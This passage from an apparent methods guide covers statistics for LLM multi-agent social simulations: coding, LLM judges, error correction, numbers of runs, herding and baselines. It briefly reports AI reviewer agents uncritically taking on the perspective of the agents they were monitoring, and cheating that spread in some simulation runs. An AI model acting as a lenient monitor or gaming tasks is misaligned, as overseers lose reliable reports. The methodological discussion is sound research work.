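Two groups of researchers measured Moltbook as a whole and disagreed about whether it had norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) analysed about 290,000 posts from the first twelve days, using software that converts each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The daily average of these lists soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, since an average over thousands of posts would hardly change even if the agents all ignored one another.

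Li and colleagues' tests of influence are more informative. They took each agent's posts in successive batches of, for example, ten, and measured whether the next batch moved towards the agent's best-rated posts and away from its worst-rated ones. On average it did neither, and the results were much the same when they shuffled the ratings at random. After agents commented on a post, their own posts did not shift towards it any more than towards a random post from the same day. The most influential accounts changed from day to day.

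These results are evidence against strong mutual influence, but they have some limits. The test of commenting compared windows of about 20 posts before and after each comment, whereas the average author in the dataset wrote only seven or eight posts in total, so the results mostly describe very active accounts. The evidence on consensus is weaker. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references. The other 30 may have gone unanswered simply because few agents saw them. Li and colleagues also assume that no people took part in the interaction, which is hard to defend after the leaks. If people wrote many of the posts, those posts could have hidden some adaptation among agents that ran by themselves.

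Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied about a million posts from the first month and concluded that agents converge on community norms, enforce them and respond strongly to rewards. The disagreement comes partly from what each group measured. To study rewards, Feng, Huang and colleagues calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. This measures how much agents wrote, while the other group examined what agents wrote about. The share could also exceed one half without any response to votes if posts from the first days, when excitement was high, attracted the most attention.

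To identify norms, Feng and colleagues sorted the posts of 189 communities into 861 clusters by similarity. They gave a language model, GPT-5.1-nano, the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster, and it classified 406 clusters (47 per cent) as showing a clear norm. Because each cluster contained similar posts and the model received only the most typical ones, a recurring pattern was almost to be expected. Such a pattern could be a norm, but it could also come from one owner's template or the usual style of a common model.

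Feng and colleagues found better evidence in how agents reacted to the spam campaign, a series of posts for trading a token. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they identified 886 posts discussing the spam, 305 of them complaints. Complaining about a breach is closer to enforcement than repeating a format is, but the complaints alone do not show that anyone posted less spam as a result.

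### From text to categories

The word "norm" in that result depends on a decision about each cluster. Researchers call this kind of decision *coding*, which means assigning pieces of text to categories to count them. They usually use a *codebook*, a written list of categories with definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases.

Even answers to simple questions can be hard to code. When Park's team asked an agent named Tom about the Valentine's party, he was not sure that there was one, but remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella there. A codebook might count Tom as knowing about the party only if he directly says yes, or it might accept any memory of the event. Either rule is defensible, but the researchers should choose one before they see which produces the better result. For norms, the codebook would have to distinguish complaints about a breach from general grumbling,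 and rules that agents follow from rules that they only announce.

Coding should also be *blind*, meaning that coders don't know which experimental condition a text came from or what result the researchers hope for. A coder who expects communicating agents to develop norms will probably find more norms in transcripts labelled "communication". Removing the label may not be enough, because the conversation can reveal the condition. Researchers can reduce this problem by having coders read single messages in random order, though some messages make no sense out of context.

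To find out whether the codebook works, at least two people should apply it independently to the same texts. The percentage of texts on which they agree can be misleading. If only 5 per cent of messages enforce a norm, a coder who answers "no" every time will agree with a perfect coder on 95 per cent of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coder who always answers "no" has a kappa of 0.

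*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of published LLM simulations, used three language models to vote on whether papers were eligible for the audit. The majority vote matched human decisions for 97 per cent of the 100 papers compared. Chance alone would have produced 67.3 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673), or 0.91.

Agreement that coders reach through discussion differs from agreement between coders who work independently. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled 150 clusters of Moltbook posts and discussed their differences until they agreed on all of them. Discussion can improve the labels, but the resulting 100 per cent agreement does not show whether two other people with the same codebook would have chosen the same labels, which an independent kappa estimates.

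### Language models as judges

People cannot read a million posts, so researchers increasingly use an *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies or scores what the agents said or did. A judge is cheap to run and can apply the same instructions to every message, however many there are, but it can also make the same mistake each time.

*The PIMMUR Principles* shows how much can depend on the choice of model. It asked six recent models whether anything in the prompts from published simulations could steer the agents towards the behaviour under study, and compared each model's answers with human verdicts on 33 simulations from 20 papers.

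| Judge | Simulations it passed as free of steering | Kappa against the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 73.1% | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 54.9% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.8 | 48.0% | 0.61 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 41.5% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 28.0% | 0.46 |

The audit would have found steering in about a quarter of the simulations with Gemini as the only judge, and in nearly three quarters with GPT-5.6. The most lenient model agreed least with people, but the strictest did not agree especially closely with them either. With 33 cases, a kappa near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so the ranking of the five better models means little.

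The researchers pooled the six verdicts and counted a simulation as steered if at least three models flagged it. Pooling helps when the models make different mistakes, but it does not remove a mistake that most of them share. The models seem to have shared one here. They tended to flag prompts that gave an agent personality traits, although the human experts considered this a legitimate way to create a varied population.

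The same project got a kappa of 0.91 when language models screened papers for eligibility, so a judge's reliability on one question is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Feng and colleagues' check of their judge has the same problem. The judge separated clusters of token-trading posts from other clusters almost perfectly, but these posts carry a fixed signature that a simple text search can find. The result confirms that the judge can recognise a very distinctive format, but does not show whether it can tell a norm from a habit.

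When language models compare answers, they also tend to favour longer ones, to be swayed by the order in which the answers appear and to prefer text that resembles their own. This last bias is a problem when the agents and the judge are copies of one model, since the judge may accept an odd interpretation that it would have written itself. A judge can also side with the agents it assesses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning of the agents under review. It warns that these readers were often unreliable and would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent they were reviewing.

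### What a good judge does to a rare behaviour

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly exaggerate a rare behaviour. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of messages that enforce a norm, the judge will report

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

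Suppose 5 per cent of messages enforce a norm, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 enforce a norm, and the judge correctly flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. In total it flags 140 messages, or 14 per cent, almost three times the true figure.

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, so a researcher who picks a flagged message at random as an excerpt will pick a false positive about two times in three. Reading the flagged messages before quoting them will catch many of these errors, but it does not correct the count.

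The judge in this example codes about 90 per cent of messages correctly, yet its kappa against the true labels is only about 0.43. If half the messages enforced a norm, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common the behaviour is, and researchers should report sensitivity and specificity along with it.

When both numbers are known, the formula can be solved for the true share:

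p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the correction gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, the original 5 per cent. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. Suppose the researchers estimated the specificity from 100 messages that people had coded as not enforcing a norm, and the judge got 90 right. The margin of error is about six percentage points. At a specificity of 96 per cent the corrected share would be about 12 per cent, and at 84 per cent it would be negative, which is impossible. The judge could therefore flag 14 per cent of messages even if none of them enforced a norm. The formula cannot be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to one, because such a judge flags real cases and other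 messages equally often.

A worse problem arises when the judge's errors differ between the conditions of an experiment. Suppose researchers compare agents that can talk to one another with agents that cannot, and the true share of enforcement is 5 per cent in both groups. Agents in conversation use words such as "please", "we" and "should" more often, and the judge misclassifies some of this as enforcement, so its specificity falls from 90 to 80 per cent in that group. The measured share is then 14 per cent for the isolated agents and 23.5 per cent for the talking ones, a difference due entirely to measurement error. Correcting both groups with a specificity of 90 per cent widens the gap, giving estimates of 5 and about 17 per cent. Coding more messages would only make the false difference look more certain.

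### Repairing the estimate with human coding

Researchers can correct for the judge's errors by having people code a random sample of messages from each condition without seeing the judge's answers. They can use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition, or skip the correction formula and measure the judge's error directly.

Suppose the judge flags 1,400 of 10,000 messages, or 14 per cent. People code a random 500 of them and find 25 real cases, or 5 per cent, while the judge flagged 70 of the same 500, or 14 per cent. The judge's rate in the sample is nine points too high, and subtracting this excess from its overall rate gives 5 per cent. In the group of talking agents, people coding a separate sample would find an excess of about 18.5 points, and subtracting it would remove the false difference between the groups, apart from sampling error.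 The method works for any kind of mistake the judge makes, provided the sample is random. The ten most typical posts in a cluster are not a random sample, and neither is a set of flagged messages, which would also miss the cases the judge overlooked.

For a rare behaviour, though, the judge may add very little. In this example the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, while the 500 human codes alone give a margin of about 1.9 points. The simple correction is less precise because it adds the noise of the judge's many false alarms. A version that gives the judge's answers less weight brings the margin down to about 1.7 points, the same as roughly 650 human codes alone would give. The 10,000 machine labels therefore add as much precision as about 150 extra human ones. A judge with far fewer false alarms would add much more, and researchers can use a small pilot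 sample to find out how much a judge would help before they decide how to spend their money.

These margins assume that the messages are independent, but messages from one run are not, because agents answer one another and share a history. The sample should therefore cover many runs, and the calculation should treat each run as a unit. Human coders also make mistakes, so at least two should code part of the sample independently. If they cannot agree on what counts as enforcing a norm, the researchers have no reliable standard for correcting the judge and need to revise the codebook.

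## How many runs a claim needs

Researchers who code every message in a simulation correctly have still described only that one run. To find out what such groups tend to do, they have to rerun the simulation from the beginning several times. Adding agents or messages to a single run is a poor substitute, because agents in the same run influence one another. For example, once a naming-game group has settled on M, watching a 24th agent choose M adds almost no information to having watched the first 23.

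*Pseudoreplication* means treating observations as independent when they are not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a simulated network. The packets share one network layout and one seed, so they amount to a single experiment. The guide advises reducing each run to one number, such as the share of agents that chose M, and basing tests and margins of error on those numbers.

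### Counting agents or counting runs

Whether a study counts agents or runs can change its conclusion. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, put eight copies of a Qwen model in each run. In some runs the agents received private briefing documents and discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and in others they did neither. All the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire twice. In one scenario, the answers changed more among agents that had talked. A comparison of 64 agents with 24 gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the conditions had no real effect) of 0.002. A comparison of eight runs with three gave 0.0545, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average difference was the same in both analyses, but they also used different statistical tests.

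The *design effect* measures how much precision such dependence costs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work on surveys that Kish published in 1965. For runs of m agents each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that lies between runs and not within them. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. Suppose each run has 24 agents and ρ is 0.9, as it might be when nearly every group reaches consensus. The design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.9 = 21.7, so ten runs with 240 agents are worth about 11 independent observations. Even with a ρ of 0.05, the 240 agents would be worth only about 112.

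Adding agents to a run provides little extra information when ρ is high. As m grows, the effective number of independent observations in a run approaches 1/ρ, so at a ρ of 0.9 a run with a million agents is equivalent to about 1.1 independent observations. The same limit applies to asking one model the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

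The size of ρ depends on what researchers measure. In educational trials that assign whole classes to a teaching method, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Zheng and colleagues found values between −0.079 and 0.129 for their questionnaire. The highest value gave a design effect of 1.91, which means 40 agents provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. But that value came from a condition without conversation, and agents that talked in the same scenario showed no positive correlation. The data therefore don't show that conversation made the agents in a run answer more alike, although it did change their average answer. Estimates of ρ from five or eight runs are also very rough. This is a good reason to analyse one number per run, which gives a valid comparison whatever ρ is.

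When agents never see one another's output and the program sets them up separately, each agent can count as its own unit. Conversely, whole runs can depend on one another. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that agents write to themselves, had 360 runs in one condition, ten on each of 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, but it raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs, all built from three seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, their starting opinions and the networks connecting them, and the researchers acknowledge that their intervals are probably too narrow.

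At a temperature of zero, runs may be copies of one another. In the condition with neither briefing nor conversation, Zheng and colleagues got identical budget answers from all three runs, which therefore count as one observation of that outcome. To detect such copies, *AgentCity* (2026) proposes counting the distinct outcomes across ten seeds and repeating the experiment at a higher temperature if there are typically fewer than three. But its only outcomes are success and failure, so every experiment would have to be repeated. Comparing the complete logs would work better, since runs with different histories can end in the same way.

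### What a handful of runs can show

When Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter naming game, groups settled on M in 7 of 20 runs with one version of the prompt and in 20 of 20 with another. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. The familiar margin of error breaks down at 20 out of 20, where it shrinks to zero, so they used the Wilson interval:

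{p + z²/2n ± z √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. A result of 7 out of 20 gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.57, and 20 out of 20 gives 0.84 to 1.00. The intervals are far apart, so 20 runs were plenty to distinguish the two prompts. But 0.5 lies well inside the first prompt's interval, so 20 runs were not enough to establish that this prompt favoured Q.

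If all n runs end the same way, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). Three runs that agree are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.44, so they do not show that the outcome is more likely than not. In the original naming game, all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents ended the same way, which gives a lower limit of 0.91. For Claude's 26 groups out of 40, the interval runs from just under 0.50 to 0.78.

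Researchers can also calculate in advance how many runs they need. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. To tell a true rate p₁ from a reference rate p₀ with 80 per cent power, the approximate number of runs is

n = {[1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

For a true rate of 0.35 and a reference of 0.5, the bracket is (0.98 + 0.40)/0.15, or about 9.2, and squaring it gives about 85 runs. Comparing two prompts with true rates of 0.35 and 0.5 takes more runs, about 170 per prompt, because both rates are uncertain.

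With only 20 runs, a test would detect the difference between 0.35 and 0.5 about a quarter of the time. The result would be significant in that direction only if M won five or fewer runs, so the reported rate would be 0.25 or lower when the true rate is 0.35. If journals and authors favour significant results, the published literature will exaggerate such biases.

Some claims are that something never happened, for example that no group abandoned its convention. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the *rule of three*: after n runs without the event, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n. After 20 such runs, the event could still occur in 15 per cent of runs, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300. Horiguchi and colleagues saw cheating take over in two of ten runs. If that is the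 true rate, an experimenter who stopped after three runs would have a 51 per cent chance of missing it.

When an experiment compares two conditions using very few runs, the number of runs also limits how small the p-value can be. An exact permutation test lists every way of dividing the runs between the conditions and finds the share that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the most extreme division has a mirror image with an equally large difference, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues had only three runs per condition when they first tested five additional models. They relied instead on the direction of the results across models, and later added larger tests of individual models.

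### Rerunning history

Averages and intervals are harder to interpret when a process is *path dependent*, meaning that small early accidents can decide the outcome. Within a single run, the winner tends to look inevitable. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate this with Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. A fan can still argue that the book succeeded because it was what people wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication.

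Three years earlier, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had carried out a small version of this thought experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. The study included two such experiments, and in the second the songs appeared in order of popularity. In both, each world had about 700 participants and the independent group had about 1,400. Salganik and Watts state that the unit of analysis was the group of several hundred people, not the individual, which is why the design needed so many participants.

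To measure unpredictability, the team took the difference in a song's share of downloads between each pair of worlds, then averaged over all pairs and all songs. They split the independent group at random into two halves and compared those. Outcomes differed more between the worlds than between the halves, and most when the songs were ranked by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but some of the best recovered.

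Hashemi, Ji and colleagues applied the design to language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training, and presented them as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had a short persona, picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds: one with 1,440 independent agents, eight with 720 agents who saw each song's current number of recommendations, and eight with 720 agents who also saw the songs ranked by that number. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

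With ranked lists, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models, compared with 0.00278 for independent agents. These numbers look small because 48 songs share the total. About 57 per cent of the recommendations in one ranked world would have to move to other songs to match another world run with the same model. For two independent groups of the same size, the figure is about 7 per cent. Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made little difference in the eight models tested. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the effect but did not remove it.

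Early recommendations in a world predicted later ones well. With Gemma 3 4B and ranked lists, the shares of recommendations among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with the shares among all later agents. Over the whole run, the shares had a correlation of only 0.118 with what independent agents liked. For GPT-5, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815. Models with higher scores on a general capability index usually herded less, so results from weaker models may overstate how much stronger ones would herd.

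Hashemi and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each run. In the original experiments with people, later choices moved closer to independent tastes in 15 of 16 worlds. Among LLM agents, the changes went in both directions, and with ranked lists they averaged close to zero. The contrast is suggestive, but the people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and recommended them. In a longer run, the agents' choices might still have moved closer to independent tastes.

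The analysis mostly uses the right unit of evidence. Splitting the single independent world into random halves is valid because its agents never saw one another's choices. For the influenced worlds, the researchers report correlations over 384 combinations of song and world without significance tests, because those combinations are not independent. Eight worlds are enough to detect an effect of this size but too few to estimate precisely how often a particular song wins. A song that came first in three of the eight could have a true rate anywhere between 14 and 69 per cent.

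### Averages that describe no run

Path dependence also makes averages misleading. Across the 40 groups of Claude agents, M's average share was 65 per cent, but every group agreed on one letter, so no single group had that share. Likewise, a mean cooperation rate of 80 per cent could come from ten moderately cooperative societies or from eight fully cooperative ones and two that collapsed, and the difference would matter a good deal to an operator.

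A narrow summary can hide variation too. Hashemi and colleagues note that two worlds may have the same level of inequality in success even though entirely different songs succeed, so a stable measure of inequality does not show that outcomes are stable. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, treats the variation between runs as part of what a simulation has to describe. The simplest way to show this variation is to plot one point for every run.

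If the points fall into two clusters, researchers should report how many runs are in each and describe each cluster separately. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to tests of agents' performance. It first records whether a run scored clearly above a trivial level, then analyses the scores of only the runs that did. A study of norms would report the share of runs in which any norm formed and, among those, how many agents followed it.

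### How many runs researchers use

Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that 37 per cent of those they could score on this point did not state the number of runs. One person did all the scoring, so the figure is approximate. Without the number of runs, a reader cannot tell whether a pattern appeared in 30 runs or only one.

Among papers that state their number of runs, the numbers vary widely. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) mostly uses five seeds per condition, with eight or 24 in some experiments. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses ten runs by default and five for robustness checks. Its table of these counts also marks the experiments added after peer review. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues used 30 runs per condition and treated each run as the unit of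 analysis. The next table shows which claims these numbers of runs can support.

| Runs per condition | Example | Lower limit of the 95% interval if every run agrees | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | 0.44 | 51% |
| 5 | *Social Networks of LLM Agents* | 0.57 | 33% |
| 10 | *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* | 0.72 | 11% |
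| 20 | Downes and colleagues | 0.84 | 1% |
| 30 | Ye and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.1% |

The engineers' guide calls ten seeds a practical minimum and 30 comfortable. Those numbers are sensible for large effects, but both are far below the 85 runs needed to tell 0.35 from 0.5. Doing that many runs is sometimes feasible. A run of the rebuilt naming game took about 200 calls to the model, so 85 runs would take about 17,000, roughly half as many as Downes and colleagues used for their eight versions together. Simulating from stored choice probabilities, as Flint and colleagues did, makes even 1,000 runs practical. A town whose agents talk for weeks takes far more computation, and its designers may have to settle for a weaker claim.

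Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance within one design. A thousand runs of a single prompt give a precise estimate only for that prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that even an exploratory claim should not rest on one prompt, one seed or one model.

### Runs and outcomes that drop out of the report

All these calculations assume that every run was reported. Suppose a religion emerges in one in ten runs of a simulated town. A researcher who runs the simulation 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one religion, and could write a paper about that run alone. The remedy is to report every run and choose examples by a rule. For their case study, Zheng and colleagues chose the run closest to the average for its condition, then the agent closest to the average for that run.

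Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. If a researcher tests for a difference after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this, as does using a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

Simulations also produce many outcomes, such as cooperation, inequality, agreement and the tone of messages. With 15 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 54 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, but reaching the lower threshold takes more runs. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), all five runs under one system of rules scored higher on four measures than all five runs without it. This is the clearest separation possible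 with five runs per group, and it gave a p-value of 0.0079. With 15 comparisons the threshold was 0.0033, so none of these results passed. With six runs per group, the p-value could have reached 0.0022.

Researchers can avoid much of this penalty by naming one main outcome before they see the data. Zheng and colleagues made the personality questionnaire their main outcome, but acknowledge that they did not register the choice publicly in advance, so readers cannot check when they made it.

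Crashed runs are the easiest to leave out of a report because they hardly seem to be data. Leaving them out can bias the result, though, because crashes may not be random. Agents that quarrel may write longer messages, exceed the model's input limit and stop the program. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would end in agreement and 50 in conflict, but 20 of the conflicts crash first. If the researcher discards the crashed runs, the agreement rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, instead of the true 50 per cent. If the researcher reports the 20 lost runs, readers can work out the possible range, from 50 per cent if all of them would have ended in conflict to 70 per cent if all would have ended in agreement.

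Researchers who restart a failed run must also decide which attempt counts. Zheng and colleagues disclose two attempts that they aborted and excluded before restarting under a new schedule. For some other models, they used the last complete attempt in each position, kept results that went against their hypothesis and listed all the other complete attempts. A rule like this is safe only if nobody sees an attempt's result before deciding whether to run another.

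## Baselines and tests of whether agents influence one another

Copies of one model can agree without interacting, so a pattern that recurs in every run may not result from interaction. To attribute the agreement to interaction, researchers need a *baseline*, a comparison condition that lacks the supposed cause. They can also change the messages an agent receives or the group's starting conditions, and check whether the outcome changes.

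### What each baseline can rule out

| Baseline | How it works | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | The same agents take the same number of turns but see only their own output | The agents would have changed in the same way alone |
| Agents without memory | Each agent makes one choice with nothing to react to | The model or the prompt already favours one option |
| Shuffled partners | Agents receive messages from an unrelated run, or the researcher reassigns partners in the records | Any similar input would have had the same effect |
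| Simple rule-following agents | A few lines of code play the same game | The rules of the game produce the pattern, whoever plays |
| Human groups | People do the same task | The pattern is peculiar to language models |

Isolated agents are usually the most informative baseline. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 25 agents, all copies of one small open model, debated a political question such as abortion or immigration for ten rounds. Each agent had an occupation and an assigned opinion. In 108 group runs, the agents read their neighbours' latest texts as well as their own. In 36 solo runs, the same agents reread only their own. Group and solo runs that were compared shared the same first-round texts. Another model then scored each text from −1 to 1.

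In the groups, the variance of opinion fell from 0.573 to 0.113 on average. Among the solo agents, which had no contact with one another, it fell to 0.324. More than half of the groups' fall (0.249 out of 0.460) would therefore have happened without discussion. Nearly all of the solo fall came between the first two rounds, probably in part because the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion and later prompts did not.

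Discussion still had a clear effect, since 98 of the 108 groups ended less varied than the same agents did alone. It also made agents more extreme. Their average distance from neutral started at 0.70, then rose to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 among the solo agents. The effect of discussion is therefore about 0.18 when measured against the solo agents, which is larger than the 0.08 measured from the starting point.

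Running agents in isolation removes both their interaction with other agents and the new messages they would read. To separate these effects, a researcher can give each agent messages recorded in an unrelated run on the same topic. These messages are as realistic as live ones, but their senders cannot respond to the agent. If the pattern still appears, it does not depend on the agents responding to one another.

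Researchers can also shuffle the records after a run has ended. In two of the three networks in the political debates, each agent read only six or seven others on average, so clusters of like-minded agents could have formed. The researchers counted the links between agents on the same side, then randomly reassigned the sides among the agents 20,000 times and recounted each time. After correction for the number of tests, only five of 40 runs had more such links than expected by chance. In the other 32 runs on these networks, one side had no agents left. Discussion seems to have shifted the views of whole groups and rarely created local clusters of agreement.

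The memoryless baseline takes little compute. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, the June 2026 study of naming games on networks, had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose from a shuffled list of ten letters 2,000 times with an empty memory. A model with no preference would choose each letter about 200 times. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum over the letters of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count, was 4.35. A model with no preference would score at least that high more than eight times in ten. The sample was large enough that it would usually have revealed a letter chosen 13 per cent of the time instead of 10.

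This check cannot detect a preference that depends on memory, like Llama 3.1's preference for M. Detecting one requires testing agents with filled memories or counting how often each letter wins across many runs.

The same study compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under *fictitious play*, an agent expects partners to behave as they recently have and picks the letter most likely to match. Under *reinforcement learning*, it picks the letter that has earned it the most points per use. Suppose an agent played M when its partner played Y, then P when its partner played P, then P when its partner played J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J are equally good choices because partners have played each letter once. Under reinforcement learning, the agent picks P, which has averaged 25 points from one success and one failure.

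Fictitious play described the agents' choices better at all three memory lengths. This is evidence that the agents influence one another, because their choices followed what partners had done more closely than what they had earned. It also suggests that a very simple rule explains most of the behaviour. One measure counts a prediction as correct if the agent chose any of the tied letters, but fictitious play also did better on a stricter measure based on probabilities. Both measures assess single choices. Having agents that follow this rule play complete games would show whether it also reproduces the behaviour of the group.

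Comparing LLM agents with human groups can show similarities in their behavior, but it cannot establish that the agents influenced one another, because people and models may reach the same result in different ways. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, borrowed a guessing game from Goldstone and colleagues, who had found that people solve it by taking on complementary roles. Larger groups did worse in both the human and LLM versions.

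### The coupling gain

Baselines compare whole conditions, while Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures influence on a single agent. The agent starts with an opinion from 0 to 100, learns a neighbour's opinion and gives an updated one. Yang repeats this, varying the neighbour's opinion across the scale. The slope of the agent's updated opinions against the neighbour's opinions is the *coupling gain*, γ. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 fully adopts the neighbour's opinion.

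Among five models current in June 2026, γ was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. So if the neighbour's opinion rises by 20 points, DeepSeek's answer rises by about nine points and Claude's by three. With 20 repetitions per model, the margins of error were about 0.01, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

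Yang then replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number. DeepSeek's slope was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The agents responded to what they read, but attributing the opinion to a neighbour made little difference. They seem to have treated it as evidence. Influence of this kind is not enough to show social pressure, let alone a norm.

The measurement also depends heavily on the form of the interaction. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's slope rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. With five neighbours instead of one, Claude's rose from 0.15 to 0.42. In free-text discussions among six agents, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly converged, ending with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. Agents in groups of the other three models stayed 59 to 76 points apart, although those models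 had been more responsive in the one-neighbour test.

A better predictor was how far an agent moved when it was shown a whole group's written opinions. Across 16 models, this measure correlated at −0.70 with the final spread. A test with one neighbour and one number would have ranked these groups in almost the reverse order. Yang concludes that researchers should measure influence in the same kind of interaction they want to explain.

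### Starting a group from different places

Agents may influence one another and still end up with the opinion that the model's bias would have produced anyway. Yang's second test starts groups at different average opinions and compares their final opinions. These depend on the starting average if the agents merely average their views, but are the same for every group if the model's bias dominates.

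Yang gets a formula for this from a standard model of opinion change. Each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted mixture of its neighbours' current opinions (with weight γ), its own starting opinion, and the model's own view p (with weight η). If every agent has the same total influence, the group's average m changes as follows:

mₜ₊₁ = γmₜ + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

Eventually the average stops changing. Setting both mₜ₊₁ and mₜ equal to the final value m* and solving gives

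m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

The number κ is the share of the outcome that comes from the model's own view. Suppose that view is 60 and two groups start with averages of 15 and 90.

| κ | Group starting at 15 ends at | Group starting at 90 ends at | Slope of end against start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

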